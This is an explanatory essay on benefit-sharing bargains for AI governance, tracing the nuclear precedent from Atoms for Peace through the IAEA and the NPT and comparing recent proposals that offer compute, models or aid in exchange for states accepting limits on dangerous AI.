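# Offering access to AI in exchange for support of limits on dangerous AI

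## What a benefit-sharing bargain is, and the nuclear model behind it

A benefit-sharing bargain is an agreement in which some states receive access to a technology, or a share of the money it earns, and in return accept or support limits on its dangerous forms. The best-known example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, and all members promise to help one another use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

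Several researchers have proposed a similar bargain for artificial intelligence. The frontier states, whose companies or laboratories build the most advanced AI, would give other states computing power, use of their models, money or a share in a joint laboratory. In return, the other states would back a catastrophic limit, which is a rule that forbids or strictly controls AI systems that could cause mass harm or escape human control. Most recipients would be developing states, meaning low- and middle-income countries that do not build the most advanced AI. China is a frontier state, though diplomats still often group it with the developing world.

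Some critics fear that the promised access would spread the capabilities that the limit is meant to contain. Others argue that a poor country is acting under pressure if it must accept foreign rules to get a useful technology. The strength of each objection depends on exactly what each side gives the other.

### The parts of the bargain

The offer can come from a government, a company or an international body. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) identified the United States and China as the main frontier states in January 2025, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to reach the frontier. In the United States, private firms own the leading models while the government controls exports, so a president can license a shipment of chips but cannot so easily promise another country ten years of cheap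 access to a private firm's product.

Dennis and colleagues divide what the other side receives into three kinds, based on the stages of making and selling AI: the resources that go into a system, access to the finished system, and the financial proceeds.

The resources are compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models), skilled people, data, and information about how developers train their models. Compute is scarce and expensive. By one estimate, OpenAI used $78 million worth of compute to train GPT-4, and Google used $191 million worth to train Gemini Ultra, both in 2023. States could pool compute, much as European governments pooled money for particle physics at CERN, or subsidise it for developers in poorer countries. A cloud provider can raise, lower or cut off a customer's use of compute at any time, but chips are hard to get back once they have been exported.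 A single resource may also be of little use without the others, since a country with chips but no engineers can train very little.

There are several levels of access to a finished AI system. A person can use an application such as ChatGPT. A software developer can use an API, which lets their own program send requests to a model on the owner's servers. In both cases the owner can monitor, restrict or end the use, an arrangement known as structured access. The owner can also publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published. Price and infrastructure both limit access. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet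 access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 percent were online in 2023.

Money is the most flexible of the three, because the recipient can spend it on AI or anything else. Companies could commit in advance to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, an idea called the Windfall Clause. Governments could tax AI companies and enlarge their aid budgets, or buy shares in those companies and distribute the dividends abroad. Giving money also does not directly transfer dangerous capabilities, though a recipient could use it to buy chips. The difficulty is getting donors to give. In 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on aid.

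In a benefit-sharing bargain, the recipient agrees to act in a certain way in return for the benefits. Dennis and colleagues describe this possibility when they write of making access conditional on taking part in international agreements that reduce AI risks. Much benefit sharing involves no such condition. Dennis and colleagues list three motives for benefit sharing: economic growth in poorer countries, those countries' wish to control their own technology, and the geopolitical aims of donor states. A donor with the first motive may ask for nothing. A seller asks for payment. For example, between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States approved nearly $8 million in financing to help other countries buy American AI.

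The conduct could be any of several things, and they differ greatly in cost and in usefulness:

- a vote for the limit in the United Nations or another forum, which is cheap to give and restrains nobody directly;
- a domestic law that applies the limit to companies and laboratories at home;
- inspections of data centres, or monitoring of what the shared compute is doing;
- a refusal to host forbidden projects, so that a developer who faces strict rules in one country cannot simply move the work to another;
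- help with enforcement, for example by stopping the resale of controlled chips.

The last item already has a precedent in the chip trade. To enforce its restrictions on exports to China, the United States had to coordinate with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because the supply chain runs through several countries. Those four are rich and have chip industries of their own. A developing state could contribute in other ways, perhaps by having its customs service check re-exports, or by refusing land and electricity to projects that violate the limits.

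### Support for a limit and the strictness of a limit

Support for a limit is easily confused with its strictness. Support is how many states back the limit, which ones, and how firmly. Strictness is what the limit forbids, how low it sets the threshold, and how closely anyone checks compliance. For example, 150 governments may endorse a rule that forbids almost nothing, while a very strict rule may have only three signatories.

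A bargain affects both how much support the limits have and how strict they are. Access may bring in states that would otherwise have stayed out. But those states then have an interest in what counts as shareable, and they may press to raise the threshold or soften the inspections. A frontier state that badly wants signatures may agree. So the fact that a bargain attracted members is, on its own, only weak evidence that it made the world safer.

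There are also two types of limits, which access affects differently: limits on what anyone may build, and limits on who may have something that certain states already possess.

Natural uranium, for example, contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel commonly contains around 4 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, classes uranium at 20 percent or more as highly enriched, and bomb designers prefer about 90 percent. Suppose states draw a line at 20 percent and share everything below it, including the fuel and the machines that enrich it.

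If the limit applies to every state, sharing benefits does not change the rule. A plant that produces highly enriched uranium would be a violation in any country, and the recipients would have only what every state is allowed to have.

Now suppose that five states may keep highly enriched uranium and the rest may not. This rule works by keeping a distance between the five and the others, and sharing uses up most of the distance. Robert Zarate, in a chapter of Sokolski's *Falling Behind* (2008), quotes a striking estimate by the former nuclear regulator Victor Gilinsky and two colleagues: uranium at 4 percent is already about 80 percent of the way to highly enriched uranium. A rough count of atoms makes this less mysterious. In natural uranium, each atom of uranium-235 comes with about 140 atoms of other uranium. At 4 percent it comes with 24, and at 90 percent with almost none. An enrichment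 plant has therefore removed more than four-fifths of the unwanted atoms by the time it has made ordinary reactor fuel. (Engineers measure the effort in a more complicated way, but the answer is similar.)

A short final step is a worry even under a universal ban, because a cheat has less work left to do. It is a greater worry under a rule that lets only some states have the material. Those states already have lawful stocks, working designs and experienced staff, all of which can leak, and the excluded states can cite the stocks as a reason to want their own.

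The same holds for AI. Suppose a rule barred everyone from training a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The United States and China could share every model they lawfully have without weakening that rule. But if the rule let those two countries keep such models under guard and barred all others from having them, each shipment of chips and each group of trained engineers would bring the other countries closer to what the rule denies them.

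### Eisenhower's proposal of 1953

Governments first considered limits that would apply to every state. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which states would have surrendered nuclear technology to an international body with a monopoly over all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. One common explanation is that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

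President Dwight Eisenhower took a different approach in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, contribute uranium and other fissionable material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would store and guard the material and allocate it for use in agriculture, medicine and electricity generation. A special purpose, according to Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace* (1953), was to bring plentiful electricity to the "power-starved areas" of the world.

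In the speech, Eisenhower asked nothing of the power-starved areas in return, not even that they renounce nuclear weapons. He saw it as an advantage of his plan that work could begin without the quarrels that any attempt at worldwide inspection would provoke.

The Atoms for Peace speech offered countries peaceful nuclear technology without asking for restraint in return, though people who write about AI tend to describe Atoms for Peace as the original trade of access for restraint. In a blog series, for instance, Hatz and a co-author present it as a "grand bargain" in which nations would accept oversight and limits on weapons in exchange for peaceful technology. That fairly describes what the programme later became.

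In 1953, Eisenhower was worried about the Soviet nuclear stockpile. American planners feared a "knockout blow", an attack large enough to destroy the country's 100 biggest cities. According to the lecture notes *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), he thought of a shared fuel bank that August. The United States had far more fissionable material than the Soviet Union, so if both gave large amounts to the bank, the Americans would keep their lead and the Soviets might never accumulate enough for a knockout blow. Eisenhower and his staff called this "Baruch by the backdoor". Developing countries were included partly because Moscow would suffer politically if it refused a plan they liked.

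Soviet officials identified a weakness in the plan within months. In talks in Moscow in March 1954, they asked how the United States expected to slow the spread of nuclear weapons by sharing power reactors, which produce plutonium as they run. Eisenhower's adviser Lewis Strauss had a plan to protect the material in the bank by diluting it so heavily that a thief would need a supertanker of the liquid to make one bomb. But neither he nor Eisenhower had considered the plutonium that would build up in the recipients' own reactors.

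### The IAEA and its two tasks

Negotiators took only four years to get from the speech to a working agency, in the middle of the Cold War. The University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* calls this "an incredible feat". Moving that fast meant giving up some controls. In 1956, the American ambassador, James Wadsworth, proposed that any state receiving a power reactor through the agency should hand over its spent fuel, including the plutonium in it, for safekeeping. India, the Soviet Union and a number of developing countries objected. The talks stalled, and Washington told Wadsworth to give way.

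The lecture notes *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* give three reasons. Eisenhower did not want to endanger the agency's creation, he thought economical nuclear power was at least a decade off, and his administration still cared more about the Soviet stockpile than about new nuclear states. Whichever mattered most, the United States accepted a softer rule in exchange for support. Under the final text, the agency may require a state to deposit plutonium beyond what its peaceful projects need, but must return it promptly when the state requests it for peaceful use.

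The IAEA, which came into being in July 1957, both promotes nuclear technology and polices it. Under Article II of its Statute, it is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for a military purpose.

The exchange works project by project. Under Article XI, a state that wants help with a reactor applies to the agency's board. If the board approves, the state signs an agreement not to use the assistance for any military purpose and to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to show that the material stays where it should. Inspectors then have access "at all times to all places and data" that relate to the supplied material. If they find a violation and the state does not correct it within a reasonable time, the board can suspend the assistance and demand the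 equipment back. The board must also report the violation to the UN Security Council.

Article III also bars the agency from attaching political, economic or military conditions to its help unless they fit the Statute. A recipient had to keep the supplied reactor peaceful, but did not have to vote with or buy from any particular country. The article also instructs the agency to bear in mind the special needs of "under-developed areas".

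A state that received a reactor through the IAEA had to accept inspections and agree not to use the reactor for military purposes. It could still build a nuclear weapon from uranium it had found elsewhere without violating the Statute.

For some years even that had little practical meaning. *Looking back*, a 1987 essay by Fischer, an official who had worked at the agency from the start, lists four tasks that Eisenhower had in mind for it: to reduce the superpowers' stocks of nuclear material, distribute the material, safeguard it, and act as the world's clearing house for nuclear information. Fischer writes that by 1957 none of these was likely to happen soon. Competitive nuclear power was much further away than Eisenhower had imagined, and there was a glut of nuclear material, so a fuel bank would have had few customers. Suppliers sent material abroad under American safeguards, later under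 those of the European Atomic Energy Community, or under none at all. A 1955 conference in Geneva had already revealed most of the technical secrets. The recipients therefore had a good outside option, the bargaining term for what a state can obtain without joining. An agency that offers what others already supply, but on stricter terms, cannot ask for much in return. The IAEA did not carry out its first inspection until 1962, at a research reactor in Norway.

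### The terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT turned this loose arrangement into a general exchange. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has eleven articles, five of which contain the bargain.

The bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) depends on Article IX, which defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. No state can join that group later by exploding a bomb, so the NPT is a limit on which countries may have nuclear weapons.

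Under Article I, the five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to "assist, encourage, or induce" any other state to make or acquire them. Under Article II, every other member promises not to receive or make such weapons, and not to seek or accept help in making them.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all fissionable material in all its peaceful nuclear activities. The 1957 Statute was much narrower and required a state to open only the assisted project to inspection. Article III also bars suppliers from sending nuclear material, or equipment made specially for processing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. This rule covers states outside the treaty too, which makes staying out less attractive. The article does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept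 inspections.

Article IV is the recipients' side of the exchange. Its first paragraph leaves untouched the "inalienable right" of every party to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, on equal terms with the others and "in conformity with Articles I and II". Diplomats have argued over this wording ever since. It protects a right that the parties supposed they already had, which gives recipients a stronger position than a favour that the supplier might withdraw. The closing words tie the right to the promises about weapons, so a state that breaks Article II cannot invoke Article IV in its defence.

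It is much less clear what the tie means for a state that has broken no rules but is building a plant that could make bomb material. On a broad reading, the right covers any technology with a civilian use, as long as the owner declares it and lets inspectors in. Sokolski calls this reading mistaken and would protect only activities in which inspectors could detect a diversion to weapons in time to stop it. The treaty does not settle the matter, because it does not list which technologies count as peaceful.

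The second paragraph of Article IV adds a duty to help. All parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, and those in a position to do so must contribute to nuclear energy in other states, with consideration for the needs of developing areas. The paragraph specifies no amounts, dates or particular suppliers. Article III also says that safeguards must avoid hampering members' economic and technological development. The drafters evidently foresaw that inspection and promotion would conflict, and gave developing states text to cite when they did.

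Under Article VI the parties undertake "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. This applies to every party, but only the five nuclear-weapon states have much to disarm. They are required to negotiate, with no deadline and no inspectors. Article III, by contrast, required each non-nuclear-weapon state to begin negotiating a safeguards agreement within 180 days of the treaty's taking effect, or by the day it joined if that was later, and to bring the agreement into force within a further eighteen months. More than fifty years later, the members still argue about the disarmament obligation. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* reports that the 2026 review conference closed without an agreed outcome, the third in a row to do so. Chatham House's *Global cooperation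 on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) lists the Iran war and the five powers' resistance to serious talk of disarmament among the obstacles.

In 1995 the members agreed to keep the treaty in force indefinitely, but any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

### What the recipients have to give up

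Each non-nuclear-weapon state that signed the NPT surrendered an option of its own. Some had little prospect of using it soon. But a government with engineers, a reactor and enough years could realistically hope to build a bomb, and Article II took that choice away. The abstention had value to the nuclear powers because the alternative was credible, and the access promised in Article IV was, in part, payment for it. (Why particular governments signed is a separate matter, and peaceful technology was only one of their reasons.)

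Most developing states have no such option in AI, because they cannot now build the systems that a limit aimed at catastrophic risks would forbid. The United States and China control far more compute than any other country, and Dennis and colleagues cite a forecast that the compute for a single training run could cost as much as $1 billion by 2027. Malawi or Bolivia would give up nothing today by promising not to train such a model, and the promise would be of almost no benefit to the frontier states.

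This leaves developing states with other valuable things to offer: votes, domestic rules, a refusal to host, and help in policing the chip trade. Their value is harder to estimate, and a frontier state may be tempted to offer promises as vague as those in Article IV in return.

An AI bargain may also have to restrain the states offering access more than the NPT did. Under the NPT, those states kept their weapons, and the treaty could still achieve a good deal because its main aim was to stop more countries from building a bomb. If the danger is an AI system that escapes human control, it will most likely appear in a laboratory in a frontier state. A limit that binds only the states receiving access would not cover that laboratory. The frontier states would have to restrain themselves, as the nuclear-armed states promised to do in Article VI of the NPT.

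Hatz and a co-author point out further mismatches. AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material, so it is hard to separate what can be shared from what can't, and nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced system is safe. In the review of the nuclear analogy, Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. That seems right in this case, with one qualification: the cost of reaching any given level of AI capability has been falling, so a system that only two countries can build now may be within reach of thirty in a few years. A developing state that signs a permanent limit today gives up little now but possibly a great deal later, and its negotiators would be wise to seek benefits that reflect that possible later loss.

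## Proposals that offer access in return for accepting limits

Since 2024, researchers at universities and think tanks, most of them in Britain, the United States and Switzerland, have published plans to trade access to AI for support of limits on dangerous AI. The plans differ over what recipients would get, who would run the arrangement and, most of all, what would happen to a country that refused.

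### The argument for a bargain

Supporters seldom set out the whole argument in one place, but their papers together supply four premises:

1. A catastrophic limit works only if nearly every state that could host a forbidden system takes part.
2. States without the technology will reject a limit if they think its purpose is to keep them behind.
3. Access to the technology gives those states a reason to accept the limit.
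4. Suppliers can make access conditional, so that a state loses it by breaking the limit.

If all four hold, frontier states should offer access and ask for acceptance of the limit in return.

The first premise depends on how fast other developers catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The number of countries to worry about also grows, because each year better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 40 in five years.

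A single country that stays out of an agreement might undo its limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the size of training runs. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, buys enough chips for a run as large as the cap allows and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so Finke would let signatories withdraw on four months' notice to stay ahead of the newcomer, and those withdrawals could end the cap.

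On the second premise, *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) argues that most nations will refuse binding rules if the countries with the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". It cites a 2024 count by a United Nations advisory body, which found that 118 countries belonged to none of the major international AI governance initiatives and only seven, all developed, belonged to every one. The count is good evidence that most states have had no hand in writing the rules, but weaker evidence that they would reject a limit for that reason, since some may have stayed away because they lacked staff or interest.

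The third premise is that access can compensate states for accepting limits. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, reasons that safety rules and export restrictions burden the states that adopt them, and that a share of AI's benefits would make up for it. This is plausible for a government that already sees some sense in the limit but minds the burden. A government that suspects a trick would presumably want much more. O'Keefe concedes that nobody is close to knowing what an attractive and fair scheme would look like.

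The fourth premise has the most technical support. An owner can end structured access at any time, and exported chips, though hard to take back, become outdated quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that each generation falls behind within years or even months, so a country that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying. It also has few suppliers to choose from. Many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

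This approach has two gaps. A country that only wants to run existing models can manage for a long time with old chips, and another supplier may ask for less in return. O'Keefe expects competition from Chinese technological aid that comes with fewer rules. Dennis and colleagues report that people now associated with the Trump administration have urged spreading American AI abroad to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets. A frontier state that mainly wants influence has little reason to ask its customers for restraint.

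The argument also works only if the shared technology does not itself provide the capabilities being limited, a premise the list leaves out. O'Keefe recognizes the danger that a recipient could collect chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them.

### Using chips to attract members and enforce the rules

Chips for Peace, by former OpenAI employee O'Keefe, is a plan for the United States and its democratic allies, which together contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. These countries would form the core, and most other states could join by making the same three commitments.

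The first commitment is to regulate frontier AI at home, so that any frontier system a company builds or deploys in the country meets common safety standards. The second is to share benefits. The states that gain most from AI would pay into programmes for the others, especially members in the Global South. The third is to keep high-risk systems away from non-members by controlling exports of chips, and perhaps of large-scale cloud computing, and by better protecting model weights against theft.

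O'Keefe would keep the safety standards narrow. Developers would test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, and the agreement would not cover models that add nothing meaningful to large-scale risks. Most developing states would have no frontier developers to regulate, but they would still have to apply the rules to systems that foreign companies deploy on their territory. Many of them lack the regulator needed to do this.

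In return they could choose among subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, help building domestic expertise, and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients "in the driver's seat" when members design these benefits, partly because some people in the Global South feel that the IAEA's programmes delivered less than promised.

An intergovernmental body would issue the safety standards, and members would write them into their own law. The body's experts could inspect, and members would also assess one another, as governments already do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. A member that failed to comply would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. A state that never joined would face the export controls from the start. Recipients would have a large say over the benefits,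 but in practice the countries that make the chips would control whether a state could be shut out.

That power is shrinking. O'Keefe left open whether China could join, and acknowledged that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the scheme if China stayed outside. In September 2024, Belfield thought China's independence in chipmaking was years if not decades away. A little over a year later, Scher and colleagues described an emerging Chinese supply chain that already made some notable AI chips. Finke puts Chinese models only about seven months behind American ones.

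Belfield proposes an international system built on national law. Each participating country would make developers report very large training runs in advance, and later have outsiders assess the risks and audit the data centres. An International AI Agency would turn the national rules into common standards, check that states met them, and promote research, access and benefit-sharing. Belfield takes this combination of oversight and promotion directly from the IAEA's Statute.

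A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would help enforce the agency's findings. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Members could reassess a state that later complied, so the refusal would not be permanent. Belfield compares this restriction to the export rule in Article III of the NPT. The ban would not affect most electronics, because state-of-the-art AI chips make up only about 0.00026 percent of all chips.

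Someone would have to know where the chips are, so Belfield would begin with a registry that gives each chip a unique identity and records every sale. The registry could work with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, the last registered holder would be responsible for it, and auditors would make random checks. Later chips could have controls built into the hardware. One design measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message, which shows roughly how far away it is. Another makes the chip slow down or stop unless it regularly receives a signed permission.

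If the last of these worked, exporting a chip would be more like structured access, because the supplier could still switch the chip off. It doesn't work yet. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant recent progress on such mechanisms and thought good ones were still two to five years away.

The main incentive is permission to buy chips, though Belfield also briefly mentions help with skills and computing infrastructure and joint projects that use AI for the public good. Access to chips matters a great deal to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which Belfield names as large importers that might resent the rule. A country that buys no frontier chips would lose almost nothing by staying out. The Secure Chips Agreement therefore looks well suited to stopping a rich state from becoming a "compute haven" (Belfield's term for a place that attracts AI developers with lax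 rules), but it would do much less to win over the many poor governments.

Permission to buy advanced chips is a reward only for states that cannot already buy them. American export controls keep these chips from China, so Belfield can fairly say that the agreement would give China a way to regain access. A country that can buy them freely today would have to meet a new condition to keep doing so.

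Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, probably without China, and thinks the chip agreement needs the active help of only five suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield also counted President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among the national rules to build on, but the United States rescinded it in January 2025.

### What the United States could buy with a share of the benefits

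*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) discusses what the American government could get other states to do by sharing the gains from AI, which Justen calls strategic benefit-sharing. It does not propose a particular treaty.

One use is to recruit members for a coalition like O'Keefe's. Another is to protect the American lead, so that American developers could slow down for safety work without a rival overtaking them. For instance, the United States might give a competitor specialised defensive AI models in exchange for a credible promise to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal model weights. It might also offer Taiwan money and more military protection to secure the supply of chips. Justen's historical model is the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that helped rebuild Western Europe after 1945 and strengthened American alliances there. The comparison is rather loose,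 since the recipients of Marshall aid did not have to give up a technology.

Justen's most useful contribution is to distinguish sharing benefits from sharing power. Sharing benefits, such as aid or monitored use of a model, leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged. Sharing power changes that balance, as when a government hands over the weights of a frontier model or grants a veto over its release. The boundary is blurry, because a large enough payment that nobody can take back is also a form of power.

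The distinction helps in judging what a government might want in return for a given concession. A government that agrees to check re-exports of chips might settle for cheap access to models. China would be very unlikely to abandon its most advanced AI programme for that. It would have to consider that the United States might later break the deal and keep sole control of the technology, leaving China with very little.

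For ordinary benefits, Justen describes many ways to share a model while holding something back. The owner could offer a narrow system for health care or logistics instead of a general one, or a general model one to three generations behind the best. It could also filter the answers, monitor the use, slow the model down, limit how many copies run at once, or offer only structured access.

Justen mentions in a footnote that the easier a benefit is to revoke, the more the recipient has to trust the giver. This puts the third and fourth premises of the argument in tension. Access that Washington can cancel overnight is useful for enforcing a limit, but a cautious government will for that reason give it less weight when deciding whether to sign.

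Under this approach the United States would make nearly all the decisions. Other states might get what Justen calls "seats at the table", such as a chance to add tests for new American models, though a seat with real authority would count as power-sharing. A country that refused would go without the benefits. Justen proposes no general penalty for refusing, but in return for the benefits Washington might ask its allies, among other things, to support tougher sanctions and export controls against competitors.

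### Proposals that begin with development

In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) start from the position of the recipients. They worry that billions of people, especially in what they call the Global Majority (roughly the developing world), may never get meaningful access to AI's benefits. Their Oxford-led framework combines three things that governments usually handle separately: redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. They define benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety", and set out what developing states need before they can use that access.

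The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), written for the AI summit that India was to host in February 2026, makes some practical suggestions. A shared infrastructure built around India's public supercomputers would host multilingual models, give partner countries computing credits and train their officials and developers. Signatories of the summit's declaration would commit to open-weight models, more representative datasets and responsible licences. Governments and companies could pool AI patents, as they have for some medicines. Developing countries would lead a review of the harms and benefits of AI systems in use.

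The summit recommendations do not make any of this help conditional on a vote, a domestic law or an inspection, and they include no penalty for a country that declines. A supplier also could not easily add a condition to an open-weight model later. The recommendations amount to aid with safety standards built in. They might make developing states more open to a limit, but they do not oblige any country to accept one.

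Stauffacher's paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, a Geneva think tank, restores the exchange of access for limits. It divides AI governance into three layers. The first would be a narrow core of binding rules on loss of human control over the most advanced systems and on the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. In the second, states would cooperate voluntarily on technical matters such as testing methods and incident reports. National governments would decide everything else, from rules on content to industrial policy.

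Stauffacher's proposal is modeled on banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on shared standards for the banks whose collapse would endanger the global system, and left the rest of banking to national supervisors. Stauffacher would treat an AI system as equivalent to those banks if it both used 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs) in training and had abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. The European Union's AI Act presumes a systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, a lower threshold, so Stauffacher's shared standards would cover only the most advanced AI systems.

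American, Chinese and European systems would face the same obligations. The core would therefore limit what anyone may build, which makes it easier to combine with sharing. Stauffacher adds that no country loses much by agreeing to avoid outcomes that would endanger them all. That is true, but governments would be agreeing to rules about particular systems, and the paper specifies which systems the core covers more exactly than it specifies what their developers would have to do.

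The access side of the plan has three main parts: help for countries in adapting open models to their own languages and needs, regional computing facilities, and public funding for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. Development banks would finance electricity, internet connections and skills along with the hardware. Stauffacher warns that many people in the Global South think the nuclear powers delivered less than they promised under Article IV of the NPT, and wants AI access to be "real, funded, and early".

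Stauffacher also identifies a security reason for recipients to want their own computing capacity. In 2026, strikes on data centres in the Gulf disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting. A government that saw this may well prefer chips on its own soil to an account with a foreign cloud company, though cloud access is the easiest kind for suppliers to control.

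States would negotiate the obligations and the access together in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the UN's scientific panel on AI would review the threshold. Stauffacher does not specify a penalty for refusing. Two other papers make similar proposals. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends a single negotiated roadmap for managing risks and widening access. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes coordinated management of computing power and chips, together with controlled technology transfers so that developing countries can catch up.

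### What the superintelligence draft offers smaller states

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, wrote their draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. They think such AI could well cause human extinction. They would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundred to a thousand times below the level at which Stauffacher's core begins, with special exemptions for uses such as medicine. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

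Even smaller states would have to ensure that any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, is kept in a declared, monitored facility. A university in Nairobi with 20 such chips would have 120 days to register them and, if necessary, move them. Members would also have to ban certain AI research and admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours.

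Members would get little in return. They could own and run AI chips under supervision, and buy more from one another with a presumption of approval. Buying machines for making chips would require the consent of both the United States and China. Members would gain no right to use models that others had trained. Scher and colleagues say that access to AI infrastructure, along with security, could encourage states to join, and they mention pooled resources as one step on a hypothetical path to the treaty. But none of the draft's fifteen articles creates a fund or an aid programme, and the draft has no equivalent of the promise of help in Article IV of the NPT.

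Part of the reason is that the limit is so strict. Countries could keep using existing models, including those with open weights, and adapt them within a lower cap on further training. But without an exemption, a regional computing centre of the kind Stauffacher wants could not train a new open model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24.

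Scher and colleagues would say that the main benefit is survival, but every country would enjoy that whether or not it joined, so it gives no single government much reason to accept the inspections. Scher and colleagues expect the influence of the United States and China, backed by economic sanctions where necessary, to bring in nearly all other states, "even if some are reluctant". Finke, whose paper builds on theirs, also expects signatories to pressure the rest.

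The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which would set policy and could amend the treaty without the consent of the treaty's other members. The other members could suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years. Only the council's members would have to contribute to the regular budget.

A state that stayed out could not normally buy AI chips from members. Even ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, such as the processors in modern phones, would need the treaty body's authorisation. Outsiders could still rent AI computing from data centres in member states, unless members chose to tighten the rules. If credible evidence showed that any country, inside or outside the treaty, was trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage, seize or, as a last resort, bomb its equipment. A member that wanted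 to leave would have to give a year's notice, compared with three months under the NPT, and give up or disable its large clusters.

Finke recommends a fixed initial period for the cap, after which a new organisation would set conditions for raising it. This would require no aid from the frontier states and would ease a developing state's worry about giving up a future option.

### Which plans reward joining and which punish staying out

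| Proposal | What a member gets | What a member must do | Who decides | What happens to a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Choice of model access, computing capacity, training and cash | Regulate frontier AI; keep risky systems from non-members | Members, through a standards body; chip-making states have the most leverage | Loses access to frontier chips and perhaps cloud computing |
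| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Permission to import advanced chips; some help with skills and infrastructure | Meet the agency's standards; track chips | The agency and the chip exporters, mostly American allies | Cannot import advanced chips in large numbers |
| Strategic benefit-sharing (Justen) | Money, monitored models, protection or a consultative role | Varies with the deal | The United States | Goes without; a competitor may face tougher sanctions |
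| Oxford-led framework (Adan and colleagues) and summit plan (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) | Share of gains, technology and skills; open models and computing credits | Non-proliferation in the framework; open models and responsible licences in the summit plan | Signatories of the summit declaration, for the summit plan | No penalty in the summit plan |
| Three-layer architecture (Stauffacher) | Open models, regional computing, development finance | Accept binding rules for the most extreme systems | States in the UN dialogue, with advice from a scientific panel | No stated penalty |
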